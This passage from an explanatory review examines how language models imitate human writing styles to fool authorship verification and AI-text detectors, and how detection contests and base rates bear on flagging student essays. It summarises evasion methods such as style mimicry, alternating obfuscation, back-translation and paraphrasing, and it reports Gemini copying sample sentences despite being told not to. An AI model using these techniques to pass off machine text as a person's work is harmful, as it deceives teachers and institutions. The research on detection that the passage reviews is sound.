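One weakness of the design is that every imitation in a collection began as the same source text. This kept the content constant, but if that text was unusually hard to adapt, all the imitations would have been worse. For the chats and tweets, the source was also a string of unrelated messages. Scoring the source text before GPT-4o rewrote it would show how much closer the rewriting brought it to each target.

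### Six newer models, one of which copied

Gupta and Ishihara had six more recent models write Amazon reviews in the style of 100 reviewers. Each prompt contained three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. The short version of the prompt gave almost no further guidance, while the longer version described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote four reviews per person, for a total of 2,400. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the person's reviews was below the 0.265 threshold.

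| Model | Average distance | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.46 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

(The paper gives 0.435 for GPT-5.2 Pro, but its results for the two prompts average 0.458.)

Real reviews by two different people were 0.37 apart on average, so five of the six models produced imitations at least as far from the target as a stranger's review. The longer prompt made little difference for most models, but Grok did noticeably worse with it.

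Gemini's pass rate was much higher because it copied sentences from the samples. In each set of imitations, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, an average of at least three per review. No other model had more than 47 exact matches in a set. Some repetition is natural, but far less than Gemini's. When the researchers compared three of each person's real reviews with that person's other three, they found 58 exact matches in total. Gemini also adapted sentences, for example by replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in a reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Telling Gemini not to copy hardly reduced the number of exact matches.

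Gupta and Ishihara measured each imitation's distance from the same reviews that were in Gemini's prompt, so reusing sentences from those reviews reduced the distance. They had three more reviews by each person that were not in the prompt. Measuring the distance from those would have shown whether Gemini had learned a style or only reused sentences.

A teacher who has Ruth's old essays could catch much of this copying with ordinary plagiarism software, but only if they include the essays she gave the model. If she pasted in work from another school, the copied sentences would match nothing on file, but they would still reflect her writing habits and might help the essay pass verification. It's also unclear how many of Gemini's accepted reviews would have passed without the copied sentences.

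The other five models had the opposite fault. Their reviews shared fewer phrases with the samples than one person's reviews shared with each other. This fits Zeng and Nini's explanation that models fail to reproduce people's repetitions.

Five of the six models imitated a person more closely when that person's sample reviews were more similar to one another. How distinctive the person's style was made no reliable difference. Since all 100 reviewers were among the most consistent in the collection, the models might do even worse with ordinary writers. But consistency could also help verification, because a stricter threshold for each person could reject many imitations that passed at 0.265 while still accepting most of that person's own reviews.

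### An attack that worked about half the time

Alperin and colleagues had much more success with mimicry. They chose five prolific fan-fiction authors as targets and took pairs of stories that their program had correctly attributed to different people. A model rewrote one story in the target's style, and the attack succeeded if the program then classified both stories as the work of one author.

In the main version of the attack, Mistral worked out the target's style from four to eight of their stories and then applied it to the other person's text. This succeeded about 50% of the time on average with Mistral, and 55% with Mixtral, a larger model from the same company. An alternative built on GPT-2 averaged 44%. The widely quoted figure of 78% is the best result for a single target author. More samples didn't necessarily help, as Mistral's average rose to 61% with three stories per author.

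The imitations would not always fool a reader. In one example, a plain third-person passage about a character's relief became first-person slang, including "Holy crap". A person who knew the original would notice the change in point of view at once.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Imitator | Verification method | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | GPT-4 with one sample | Feature-vector difference | 26% of short answers, 20% of reports |
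| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o with four kinds of prompt | Six methods | A minority |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Six models with three samples | LUAR | 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0–2.5% for the rest |
| Alperin and colleagues | Small open models with several samples | BigBird | 50–55% on average, up to 78% for one author |

The attacker's effort alone can't explain much of the gap. The most successful attackers in the table used some of the weakest models. Their procedure was more elaborate than a single prompt, but Zeng and Nini also went beyond a single prompt, adding planning and voting, and gained nothing.

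The choice of verification method probably matters more. AdHominem's results were inconclusive for the same imitations that STAR firmly rejected, so a study using only AdHominem would have reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Alperin and colleagues used only one program and gave it only about 250 tokens of text, and verification is harder with so little text. Gupta and Ishihara used reviews of about 700 words, and Zeng and Nini compared tweets using 2,000 tokens of known text and 500 of questioned text.

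The studies also measure success differently. Alperin and colleagues counted only pairs that the program had judged correctly before the attack, so imitations that changed no verdicts would score 0%. Oliveira and colleagues counted every imitation, including those that the program might have accepted regardless of how GPT-4 wrote them. The program accepted 37.5% of short answers by other students, so its 26% acceptance rate for imitations is better read as a failure of mimicry than as a success rate of one in four.

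None of these four teams tested the strongest attacks. Zeng and Nini describe their imitator as entry-level and suggest that a more serious attacker might use a verification program's scores to improve the imitation step by step. That approach has worked against AI-text detectors. An attacker could also fine-tune a large model on one person's writing. Fine-tuning on novelists' books hid nearly all of GPT-4o's imitations from Pangram and GPTZero, but the four studies don't report how fine-tuning a large model would affect verification. Alperin and colleagues did fine-tune GPT-2 on a few stories by each author, but GPT-2 is too old and small for the result to show much about what a newer, larger model could do.

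### Obfuscation and mimicry in turn

Someone who wants to get past both kinds of program might combine the two methods. Ruth could have a model disguise the source of an AI essay and then rewrite the result in her style. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) studied a related process that starts from human writing. They used speeches by American presidents, Quora posts, and essays by ordinary people.

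They first tested obfuscation and imitation separately with four language models, one of which, OpenAI's o3-mini, also served as the verification program. It received an obfuscated or imitated text as a sample of an author's writing and had to say whether the same person had written the original. It linked the two texts in 51% to 76% of cases after obfuscation, depending on the model and the kind of text, and in 59% to 89% after imitation, with Gemini 2.0 the best mimic. These ranges overlap, and it's hard to say how much of either result reflects recognition of style without knowing how often o3-mini would have linked a stranger's text to the same original.

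On a simpler measure, imitations were barely closer to the author's vocabulary than deliberately disguised texts were. Their average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the disguised texts.

Nguyen and colleagues then alternated imitation and obfuscation for five rounds, each time starting from the previous output. Obfuscation usually had the stronger effect. Each new imitation recovered some of the author's style, but less than the one before, because obfuscation had removed information that the model couldn't restore. The subject matter also drifted, and speeches about elections, health or war became more generic and repetitive.

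The researchers also ran the texts through GPTZero. The first imitations often scored as the most human, especially for the speeches, and the obfuscated texts consistently scored as machine-written. After the second round, GPTZero generally classified the Quora posts and essays as AI, even after a fresh attempt at imitation. Using an ordinary chatbot to hide an author can therefore defeat verification while making the text easier for a detector to catch. A commercial humanizer might behave differently, because its makers design it to evade detectors, whereas these models were told only to conceal the author.

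### The same imitations, given to verification and to GPTZero

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches most directly in *Catch Me If You Can?* (they are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested humanizers). They collected news articles, work emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 people, and had GPT-4.1 summarize each of about 40,000 real texts. Six other language models then each wrote a new version of each text from its summary, imitating five other samples by the same person.

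Two neural networks, trained on other writing by the same people, predicted whether each imitation and the corresponding real text had the same author. These networks were right 88% to 91% of the time on pairs of human texts. GPTZero classified each imitation as human-written or AI-generated. It classified at least 99% of the real texts as human-written. The table shows results for two of the models.

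| Kind of text | GPT-4o: accepted by verification | GPT-4o: passed GPTZero | Gemini 2.0 Flash: accepted by verification | Gemini 2.0 Flash: passed GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 0.1% | 97% | 20% |
| Work emails | 96% | 17% | 96% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 64% | 0.7% | 66% | 21% |
| Blog posts | 19% | 0.5% | 21% | 19% |

On these figures, the detector did better than verification. It caught nearly all of GPT-4o's imitations except the emails, and for every kind of text it missed fewer of Gemini's imitations than verification did, though only narrowly for blogs. This advantage may not last with newer models, since GPTZero missed 24% of scientific imitations in Epoch AI's 2026 test. But the results don't support a general claim that verification is harder to fool than a detector.

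The comparison is unfair to verification because each imitation followed a summary of the text that the networks compared it with. A match could therefore reflect shared content instead of style.

Wang and colleagues also had four of the models write from the summary alone, without samples of the author's writing. The networks accepted 93% to 94% of these news articles and about 85% of the emails. Including the samples raised acceptance by only two to four percentage points for news and about 11 for emails. Most of the imitations' apparent success therefore did not come from imitating the author's style.

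Samples affected GPTZero's verdicts much more for some models than for others. The share of Gemini's emails that passed as human rose from 2% without samples to 54% with them. GPT-4o's news articles almost never passed, with or without samples. The researchers suspect that GPTZero was better tuned to text from OpenAI's models.

Changing the samples could also affect detection much more than verification. In a follow-up test with three models, the researchers chose samples about as long as the text the model had to write. For forum posts, the share that passed GPTZero rose from 11% to 52%, while the share that verification accepted rose only from 68% to 70%. Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference to either share.

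A text that fools one kind of program may therefore fail the other. The paper doesn't report how many imitations passed both, but the separate pass rates set limits on that number. At most 19% of Gemini's blog posts passed both, because only 19% passed GPTZero. At least 50% of its emails passed both, because 96% passed one test and 54% passed the other.

Zeng and Nini also tested GPT-4o on emails from the same collection, which came from the American energy company Enron. Their methods mostly rejected its imitations, while Wang and colleagues' networks accepted 96%. Zeng and Nini attribute the difference partly to the use of a specially trained network instead of established forensic methods. The shared content is probably at least as important. Comparing each imitation with a real email by the same person on a different subject would separate the two explanations. It would also be closer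 to how a teacher compares a new essay with old ones.

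## Treating the machine as the author to be verified

So far, verification has meant comparing a questioned text with one person's earlier work. A teacher could also check whether an essay matches known writing by a chatbot such as GPT-5.5. In *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) argue that AI detection is a verification problem and that most developers wrongly treat it as attribution.

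Like any attribution program, an ordinary detector chooses from a fixed list, here "human" and "machine", and learns the boundary between them from training texts. The boundary will be in the right place only if those texts represent both classes. A developer can always generate more machine text, but no collection of human text can represent everyone who writes.

### Writers A and B

Bevendorff and colleagues explain the difficulty with a thought experiment in which a text can come from only two sources, a human writer called A or a model whose writing is perfectly humanlike. Attribution can still work, because the model may write like a human without writing like A, and the classifier only has to learn what distinguishes the model's writing from A's.

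Then someone submits a text by a second person, B, whose work isn't in the training data. The classifier can only label the text as A's or the model's. The first label names the wrong person but still correctly counts the text as human, while with the second, B faces a false accusation of using AI.

Suppose the classifier uses only average word length (the numbers here are invented). Writer A averages 5.1 letters per word and the model 5.7, so training puts the border at 5.4. Writer B averages 5.5, so the classifier mistakes B for the model. Adding B's work to the training data moves the border to 5.6. But writer C averages 6.0, and no single border can separate all three writers from the model. The classifier now needs both a lower and an upper border, perhaps 5.6 and 5.8, and every new writer near that range forces it to narrow.

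Bevendorff and colleagues say that this strategy can't keep up with the number of human writers and new models. They think researchers already follow it without realising, by compiling ever larger collections of human and AI text. They similarly criticise Sadasivan and colleagues' theoretical limit on detection for treating all human writing as one source.

The alternative is to model the machine alone. A verifier for one model would work like this:

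1. Collect many texts by the model, preferably of the same kind as the questioned text.
2. Measure how much they vary.
3. Accept the questioned text as the model's work only if it falls within that normal range.
4. Leave every other text unclaimed.

"Unclaimed" is a weaker verdict than "human" because a text outside the range could be by Ruth, her brother or a different chatbot. If a second model averaged 6.1 letters per word, its text would fall on the machine side of the original border at 5.4, but a verifier for the first model would leave it unclaimed.

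Pangram's experience suggests that the usual strategy is more viable than the argument implies. Its hard-negative mining adds wrongly flagged human texts to the training data, just as the thought experiment adds B's work, and this made false positives far rarer. Bevendorff and colleagues accept that attribution has worked well so far, because AI text often lies far outside the range of typical human writing. Their argument is mainly about future models whose text no longer stands out in this way.

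### What their tests found

Some of the giveaways were simple. Human writers averaged 5.1 letters per word across six public collections of human and AI text. In three of them, the models averaged between 5.4 and 6.1, so a detector could have done very well by measuring word length alone.

But what counts as normal for a human depends on the kind of writing. Bevendorff and colleagues also measured entropy, here meaning how varied a text's three-character sequences are. In one collection of news articles, people's writing was more varied than almost every model's. But student essays were so much less varied than news that a detector trained only on news would have misclassified them as AI text. Such a detector could flag Ruth's essay just because it is a school essay.

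To see how detectors handle an unfamiliar model, the researchers trained simple classifiers, each using the frequencies of 800 words to distinguish human news articles from articles by one family of models. On new articles from the same collection, each classifier missed at most 7% of the text by the family it was trained on. But only the classifier trained on OpenAI's o1, then one of the newest models, could recognise o1's articles. It also caught text by other models about as well as the classifiers trained on GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

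The classifiers also mistook some human-written texts for machine output. False-positive rates were at most 5% within the news collection, but on a mixture of texts from the other collections they rose to between 10% and 20% for every classifier except the one trained on o1.

Binoculars showed the opposite tradeoff. It flagged almost no human text in any collection, but it failed completely to detect o1 text at both of its standard thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.97 reduced the miss rate to zero but caused it to flag 40% of human texts.

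Because the original version of Binoculars uses two models from the Falcon family, Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that it may be "an effective Falcon LLM verifier" that correctly ignores o1, rather than a detector that failed. This fits their argument, but they didn't test it. The articles on which they measured its misses included none by Falcon, because they couldn't get sensible articles out of that model. Binoculars had also caught most of ChatGPT's output in 2024, which a program that recognised only Falcon would have missed.

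They also ran unmasking, which repeatedly removes the features that best distinguish two texts and tracks how quickly the texts become hard to tell apart. For most models, they used 200 pairs of human articles, 200 pairs of articles by the same model, and 200 pairs with one human article and one by the model. The features were the 250 or 500 most common three-character sequences.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 behaved unlike any normal author. With 250 sequences, two articles by the same model were easier to tell apart than articles by two different people, but with 500 they were very hard to tell apart. GPT-4o and o1 were more consistent. Their articles resembled each other more than two people's articles usually do, whichever set of features the researchers used, and they differed from human articles about as much as one person's articles differ from another's.

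These results fit the prediction that newer models will look like individual authors. However, nearly every human pair consisted of articles by two different people, and one model should be more consistent than two unrelated journalists. Testing whether o1 is as consistent as a single person would require pairs of articles by the same journalist. Bevendorff and colleagues say the evidence doesn't establish that o1 has a distinct style.

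The paper doesn't build a verifier for a single model either. Even the classifier that recognised o1 had learned to distinguish o1's articles from human ones. The experiments are good evidence that detectors can miss an unfamiliar model, but they don't show whether modelling the machine alone would do better.

### Problems with a verifier for each model

Models may never become as varied as human authors. Bevendorff and colleagues concede that models could converge on a recognisable "mean style", an average of all human styles that no actual person uses. An ordinary boundary between human and AI text might then keep working. Desai and colleagues found that GPT, Claude and Gemini each have a house style, which suggests several recognisable styles instead of one, but these are still easy to identify when nobody asks the models to hide them. The boundary could also blur if people who read a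 lot of AI text pick up its habits.

If each model has its own style, somebody has to build and maintain a verifier for each one. One verifier may cover several models, since the classifiers trained on GPT-3 and GPT-4 could each recognise the other's text. But a new model's style can differ from those of all its predecessors, as o1's did. Users can also create variants that no verifier covers. A verifier trained only on GPT-4o's default style would probably not recognise text from the copies that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on novelists' books.

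False positives would also add up across verifiers. If a school ran 50 of them, each wrongly attributed one human essay in 1,000 to its model, and their errors were independent, about 5% of human essays would be attributed to at least one model. Making each verifier stricter would reduce this figure but miss more AI text.

Verification doesn't require learning what all human writing looks like, but a developer would still have to test the verifier on human writing to find out how often it wrongly attributes that writing to the machine. No test sample could represent every writer, so the false-positive rate would remain uncertain for people unlike those in the sample.

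Bevendorff and colleagues call verification "a modeling paradigm, not a solution to inaccurate detection". They say their reframing calls for more caution, since wrong verdicts can harm the people involved.

They also object to how researchers test detectors. RAID, a large public collection used in several studies of rewording, contains AI texts one character long, and one of its paraphrased "human" texts consists of three dots. No detector can classify such texts sensibly. A detector that was excellent at recognising GPT-4's news articles, and nothing else, would score poorly on such a collection, even though editors might find it very useful.

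### The 2024 Voight-Kampff contest

In 2024, the PAN competitions added an AI-detection contest called Voight-Kampff, after the machine used in the film *Blade Runner* to tell humans from artificial people. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes it as a successor to the verification tasks. Teams at PAN build detectors, and teams at a partner event called ELOQUENT produce AI text to fool them.

The first contest used an easy version of the problem. Each test case paired a text by a person with one by a model, and the detector had to pick the human one. A teacher checking a single essay has no second text to compare it with. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the contest's results for 30 entries and 13 comparison systems.

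Most of the test texts came from 272 American news articles from 2021. The organisers had GPT-4 Turbo summarise each article, then had it and other models write new articles from the summaries. They also made altered versions, some with 15% of their characters replaced with look-alikes and others only 35 words long. With ELOQUENT's contributions there were 70 test sets, and competitors didn't know the alterations in advance.

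Each score averages five measures, including AUC and c@1, with a deduction for uneven results. Scores run from 0 to 1 but aren't percentages of correct answers. The table compares scores on the main collection, which had no deliberate alterations, with scores across all 70 sets.

| System | Method | Main collection | All 70 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavan and Najafi (winners) | Two fine-tuned language models plus Binoculars | 0.995 | 0.924 |
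| Lorenz and colleagues | Classifiers trained on word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.886 |
| Binoculars with Falcon | Ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity | 0.928 | 0.741 |
| Huang and Grieve | A separate language model for each known AI author | 0.955 | 0.683 |
| Text length | Number of characters | 0.602 | 0.604 |
| Compression | Similarity between two halves of a text | 0.718 | 0.544 |
| Unmasking | Similarity between two halves of a text | 0.651 | 0.467 |

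Rankings on the main collection were a poor predictor of rankings on altered text. One team fell from second place to 14th, although the organisers had to estimate part of its score because its software crashed on very short texts. Lorenz and colleagues rose from ninth to third. Their word-frequency classifiers even scored almost perfectly on German articles after training on English ones, and the organisers suggest that the classifiers had mainly learned what human text looks like. Bevendorff and colleagues later wrote that no detector can learn this for all writers, but the human texts here were all news.

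The two methods taken from authorship verification did badly. Neither used known writing by a model. The organisers adapted them by splitting each text in half and comparing the halves, assuming that AI text is more self-similar than human text. Across all 70 test sets, measuring the lengths of the two texts gave better results than either method.

Huang and Grieve came closer to treating each machine as an author. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each known model's writing and another on human writing, then measured the questioned text's perplexity under every copy. This worked well on the main collection, but its performance dropped much more on altered text than that of the leading classifiers. It isn't a pure test of verification because a single copy represented all human writers and a classifier made the final decision.

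### Single texts and disguised styles in 2025

In 2025 the organisers gave detectors one text at a time. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 24 entries in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*. The human texts included nineteenth-century fiction, news, and essays by volunteers, some of whom had tried to hide their style.

For the essays, GPT-4o first summarised each original and turned its author's habits into instructions, such as using very short sentences or adding spelling mistakes. The models then wrote new essays from the summaries, following those instructions. This is a crude form of mimicry, because the models worked from a description of the style instead of the author's own sentences. For some texts, the organisers went further and told models to write like a seven-year-old, put the verb last in a sentence or start every sentence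 with alliteration.

Dominik Macko won with a score of 0.989 by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, to label texts as human or AI. Averaged over the test sets, the detector flagged 0.6% of human texts as AI and missed 1.8% of AI texts. To prepare the detector for altered texts, Macko had put look-alike characters into part of the training data. Macko had also chosen between versions of the detector by testing them on 2,000 texts from 18 other collections, to prepare it for writing outside the training set.

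It still missed 42% of the AI texts that the organisers had paraphrased with DIPPER, although none of the other obfuscations affected it. The 42% may overstate how often it would miss ordinary paraphrases, because DIPPER's output often contained long runs of spaces and punctuation and sometimes broke down into apparently random fragments.

Most entries performed less well. The request to write like a seven-year-old was the most effective disguise after DIPPER, and it got past most detectors. Both disguises worked even better against the ten highest-ranked systems than against all entries, perhaps because the top systems were overfitted to the training texts. The volunteers' attempts to hide their style were much less effective, and detectors usually still classified those essays as human.

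ELOQUENT's teams tested other methods on 22 texts each. One team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a procedure labelled English–Hindi–English, evidently translation into Hindi and back, and the detectors missed an average of 62.5% of its texts. Another team's texts were written in the voice of an assigned persona, and the detectors missed them only 8% of the time. A general persona seems to offer little protection against detection, although this is weaker evidence about imitating a real person from samples.

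The detectors also wrongly flagged an average of 15% of ELOQUENT's human texts. The overview attributes this entirely to two of the 22 texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts could account for at most 9%, even if every detector flagged both, so there must have been other errors.

The 2025 contest also weakened the most striking result in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*. The organisers kept o1's writing out of the training data because it had been hard to detect, but this time detectors had no particular trouble with it, not even a word-frequency classifier that the organisers describe as identical to the earlier one. They suggest that training on text from GPT-4.5 may have helped, or that 300 test texts by o1 were too few. The training data also included text from o3-mini, a close relative of o1, which seems an equally good explanation.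 Each earlier classifier had trained on a single family of models, while this one trained on a broad mix. A varied training set may therefore solve part of the problem in the thought experiment, at least when a new model resembles one already in the set.

### Whether verification proved more robust

High scores during development often fell on the hidden test. *Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) describes a group of classifiers that scored 0.995 on the development texts, but the team's best entry scored 0.916 on the hidden test. Readers can check the organisers' comparison systems in the same way. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) lists their scores on a validation set with the same numbers of human and AI texts as the 2025 set.

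| System | Validation or development score | 2025 test score | Human text flagged in test | AI text missed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchitan and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.916 | 1.1% | 14.2% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.978 | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars with Llama 3.1 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Compression | 0.786 | 0.790 | 79.7% | 13.7% |

Compression was the only system in the table whose score didn't fall, but it flagged about 80% of human texts, so its stable score was of little use. Binoculars also flagged far more human text than it usually does. The organisers had run it with different language models and set its threshold for overall accuracy instead of a low false-positive rate.

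The verification-style methods were therefore no more robust than the best trained classifiers. In 2024 they scored lower on unaltered text and lost more on altered text, and in 2025 the compression method was steady but very inaccurate. Trained classifiers weren't reliably robust either, and in 2024 several scored below the text-length baseline. The winners in both years combined training with preparation for unfamiliar text, either by adding a different kind of detector or by testing on outside collections.

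The distinction between verification and attribution is less clear than this comparison implies. PAN calls both compression and the word-frequency classifier authorship verification models. By that definition, one verification method beat about two thirds of the entries in 2025. But the classifier learned from labelled human and AI texts, which is what Bevendorff and colleagues mean by attribution. Neither contest tested the method their argument supports, a verifier built only from one model's texts.

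### Mimicry in the 2026 contest

For 2026, PAN told models to change their style and imitate a specific human author. It also said the test set would include text from new models and unknown obfuscations, but in the same broad genres as the training texts.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes the entry that came seventh, with a mean score of 0.887. It combined a neural network with two simpler classifiers, one of which used 44 measures of style meant to work across genres, such as the share of words that occur only once. Its AUC was 0.979 on the 2025 test set and 0.891 on the 2026 texts. Mimicry may explain some of the drop, as may the new models and obfuscations, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

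A trained classifier could still do much better. The second-placed team scored 0.974 by training a neural network on texts carefully selected from three collections and then adjusting the network's probabilities. Another network trained on the same selection scored only 0.882, so a well-chosen training set alone was not enough.

A related PAN contest in 2026 gave a clearer example of a learned decision boundary failing on unfamiliar writing. Detectors had to classify solutions to problems as written by a person or an AI. All the training solutions were mathematical, but 84% of the test solutions came from other fields, mostly business. Condrey's classifier had an average F1 score across human and AI texts of 0.886 on the validation set and 0.690 on the test set.

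Condrey then used Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label each solution without training them for the task, and used the classifier only when they disagreed. This raised the test score to 0.85 and won first place among nine teams. The two models had not been trained on the mathematics solutions, which may be why they did better on business ones. They still made some of the same mistakes, especially on short texts, which both tended to label as AI.

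## From a score to a decision about one text

Error rates describe how a program performs on many texts. A teacher who sees a flag on Ruth's essay must judge how likely it is that AI wrote this one. That depends on the error rates and on how common AI-written essays are.

### Counting the flags in 1,000 essays

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 99 of the AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones. Although its false-positive rate is only 1%, about 8% of its 108 flags are on essays that students wrote themselves.

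The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The first row shows roughly the error rates that the best commercial detectors achieve on plainly prompted essays. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of human fiction in Epoch AI's test. The 75% detection rate is about the share of the scientific imitations that Pangram and GPTZero caught. The verification rates come from the Melbourne students' reports and GPT-4's imitations of them.

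| Test | AI essays flagged, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| Detector: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| Detector under mimicry: catches 75%, wrongly flags 1% | 75 | 9 | 89% |
| Verification: rejects 80% of AI text and 22% of genuine text | 80 | 198 | 29% |

Verification does badly here because human essays outnumber AI essays nine to one. It wrongly rejects 198 human essays, nearly twice the total number of AI essays.

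A shorter way to get the same answers uses the likelihood ratio:

- odds that a flagged essay is AI-written = odds before the test × (share of AI texts flagged / share of human texts flagged)

Before any test, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The first detector's ratio is 99/1, so a flag raises the odds to 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. Verification's ratio is only 80/22, or about 3.6, so a rejection raises the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%.

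In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) take a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and vary the number of AI-written essays. If 300 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, 97.5% of its flags are correct. That falls to 90.9% with 100 AI-written essays and 47.6% with 10. They argue that a university can't know which of these cases applies, so a detector score can't show that misconduct is more likely than not, which is the standard of proof at many universities.

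This goes too far for a good detector. A university that knows the error rates can estimate the share of AI essays from the share of flags:

- share of AI essays = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

With 108 flags in 1,000 essays, the estimated share written by AI is (10.8% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 10%. If mimicry has cut the catch rate to 75%, the same 108 flags imply 13%. The university doesn't need a precise figure, because a flag from the first detector is more likely right than wrong as long as AI wrote more than 1% of the essays. That threshold rises to 9% for the detector that wrongly flags 10% of human text, and to about 22% for verification.

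The more serious difficulty is that an average false-positive rate may not apply to the student in question. Ruth might hand in 20 essays during her degree. At a rate of 1% per essay, she would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose writing resembles AI text this term is likely to write in a similar style next term. *AI and academic misconduct*, from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales), describes a case in which an autistic student said that detection software had flagged an earlier essay and that the university had then agreed it was genuine. If the software mistakes this student's style for AI text, a second flag adds very little evidence that they used AI.

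### Requiring two tests to agree

A university could decide to act on an essay only if a detector flags it and verification also rejects the student as its author. Under mimicry, the detector flags 75 of the 100 AI essays, and verification rejects 80% of those, which leaves 60. The detector also wrongly flags 9 human essays, and verification rejects 22% of those, or about 2. About 97% of the 62 essays that fail both tests are AI-generated, but the university misses the other 40 AI essays.

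Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two programs make their mistakes independently, and they may not. A student who has just learned to write formal academic prose may sound more like a chatbot and less like her earlier self, so the same change could cause both errors. If verification rejected all 9 of the wrongly flagged essays and caught as few of the AI ones as these rates allow, both programs would flag 64 essays and be right about 55 of them. That is 86%, slightly worse than the detector alone.

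To find out, a university could run both programs on essays that students certainly wrote and count how many fail both. If the errors are independent, only about 2 in 1,000 will, so the university would need several thousand essays to measure the rate with any confidence.

A second detector is likely to add less than verification does, because both detectors look for signs of AI in the same passage. Two flags from similar programs are therefore weaker evidence than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detectors to agreement between phrenologists, which is too harsh for products that rarely flag human text. They also point out that a teacher who sees a flag and then searches the essay for "AI hallmarks", such as lists or the word "delve", may be counting the same evidence twice, because those features may have triggered the flag.

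### What a record of no errors proves

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but that doesn't make their false-positive rates zero. If the true rate is r and the passages are independent, the chance of a clean result is

- (1 − r)⁴⁹⁵

If r is 0.1%, a detector has a 61% chance of passing the test without an error. If r is 0.6%, the chance is about 5%, so a true rate of 0.6% is only just compatible with the result. For any test without errors, dividing 3 by the number of texts gives nearly the same limit.

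Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages weren't fully independent, because each of the 99 authors supplied five. If a detector always treated an author's five passages alike, the test would amount to 99 trials, and the limit would be 3%. The right figure lies between 0.6% and 3%. Among 900 human essays, those rates would produce about 5 and 27 false flags, respectively. If the detector also catches 99 of the 100 AI essays, 95% of its flags are right at the lower rate and 79% at the higher rate.

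Larger tests put tighter limits on the false positive rate. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents, which implies a rate below about 0.03%, or less than one false flag in 900 essays. But this limit applies only to writing similar to the tested texts. Epoch AI's human authors were well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers, and a seminar of second-language students may produce prose of a kind that neither collection contains.

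### What verification needs from the known texts

Nobody has set a minimum number of known texts that suits every method. Several verification tests used the Swedish students' essays, which include one to five known essays per writer, each at least 500 words long. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues, 2019) used 131,095 essays by 10,095 Danish school students, an average of 13 each, and excluded students with fewer than five. The essays averaged about 5,900 characters.

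Their neural network compared a student's latest essay with every earlier one and combined the results, giving recent essays more weight:

- weight = e^(−0.1 × months since the student wrote the essay)

The best combination tested counts a new essay 3.3 times as much as one from a year ago and 11 times as much as one from two years ago, which suggests that students' styles change quickly. Oliveira and colleagues instead merge all of a student's earlier texts into one profile. Merging makes the most of a small sample, but the profile will lag behind an improving student's writing unless it favours recent work.

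The Danish network rejected 90% of the essays that came from someone else, and 14% of all its rejections were wrong. Half the essays in the test came from someone else, so these figures imply that it rejected about 15% of students' own essays. If only 100 of 1,000 essays came from someone else, it would correctly reject about 90 and wrongly reject about 130, so about 60% of its rejections would be wrong. Stavngaard and colleagues call the results good enough for practical use, but they warn that real classes contain far fewer ghostwritten essays than their test did, and that the program should only alert a teacher, who makes the final decision.

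The known texts also have to be the student's own. If Ruth's earlier essays were ghostwritten, the first one she writes herself may look like someone else's. The Danish researchers could not remove ghostwritten essays from their data, so they treated every essay as genuine, while admitting that this was certainly false for some. Correct rejections of ghostwritten essays therefore counted as mistakes in their test.

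Essays from before ChatGPT are no longer much use as known texts for new students, because someone who starts university at 18 in late 2026 was 14 when ChatGPT appeared. Supervised writing could replace them, but a piece written in an hour without sources differs in genre from a researched essay, and that difference can cause a false rejection. A teacher could reduce the problem by setting supervised tasks that resemble the coursework, and by checking how often the program rejects honest coursework when it has only supervised samples to compare against.

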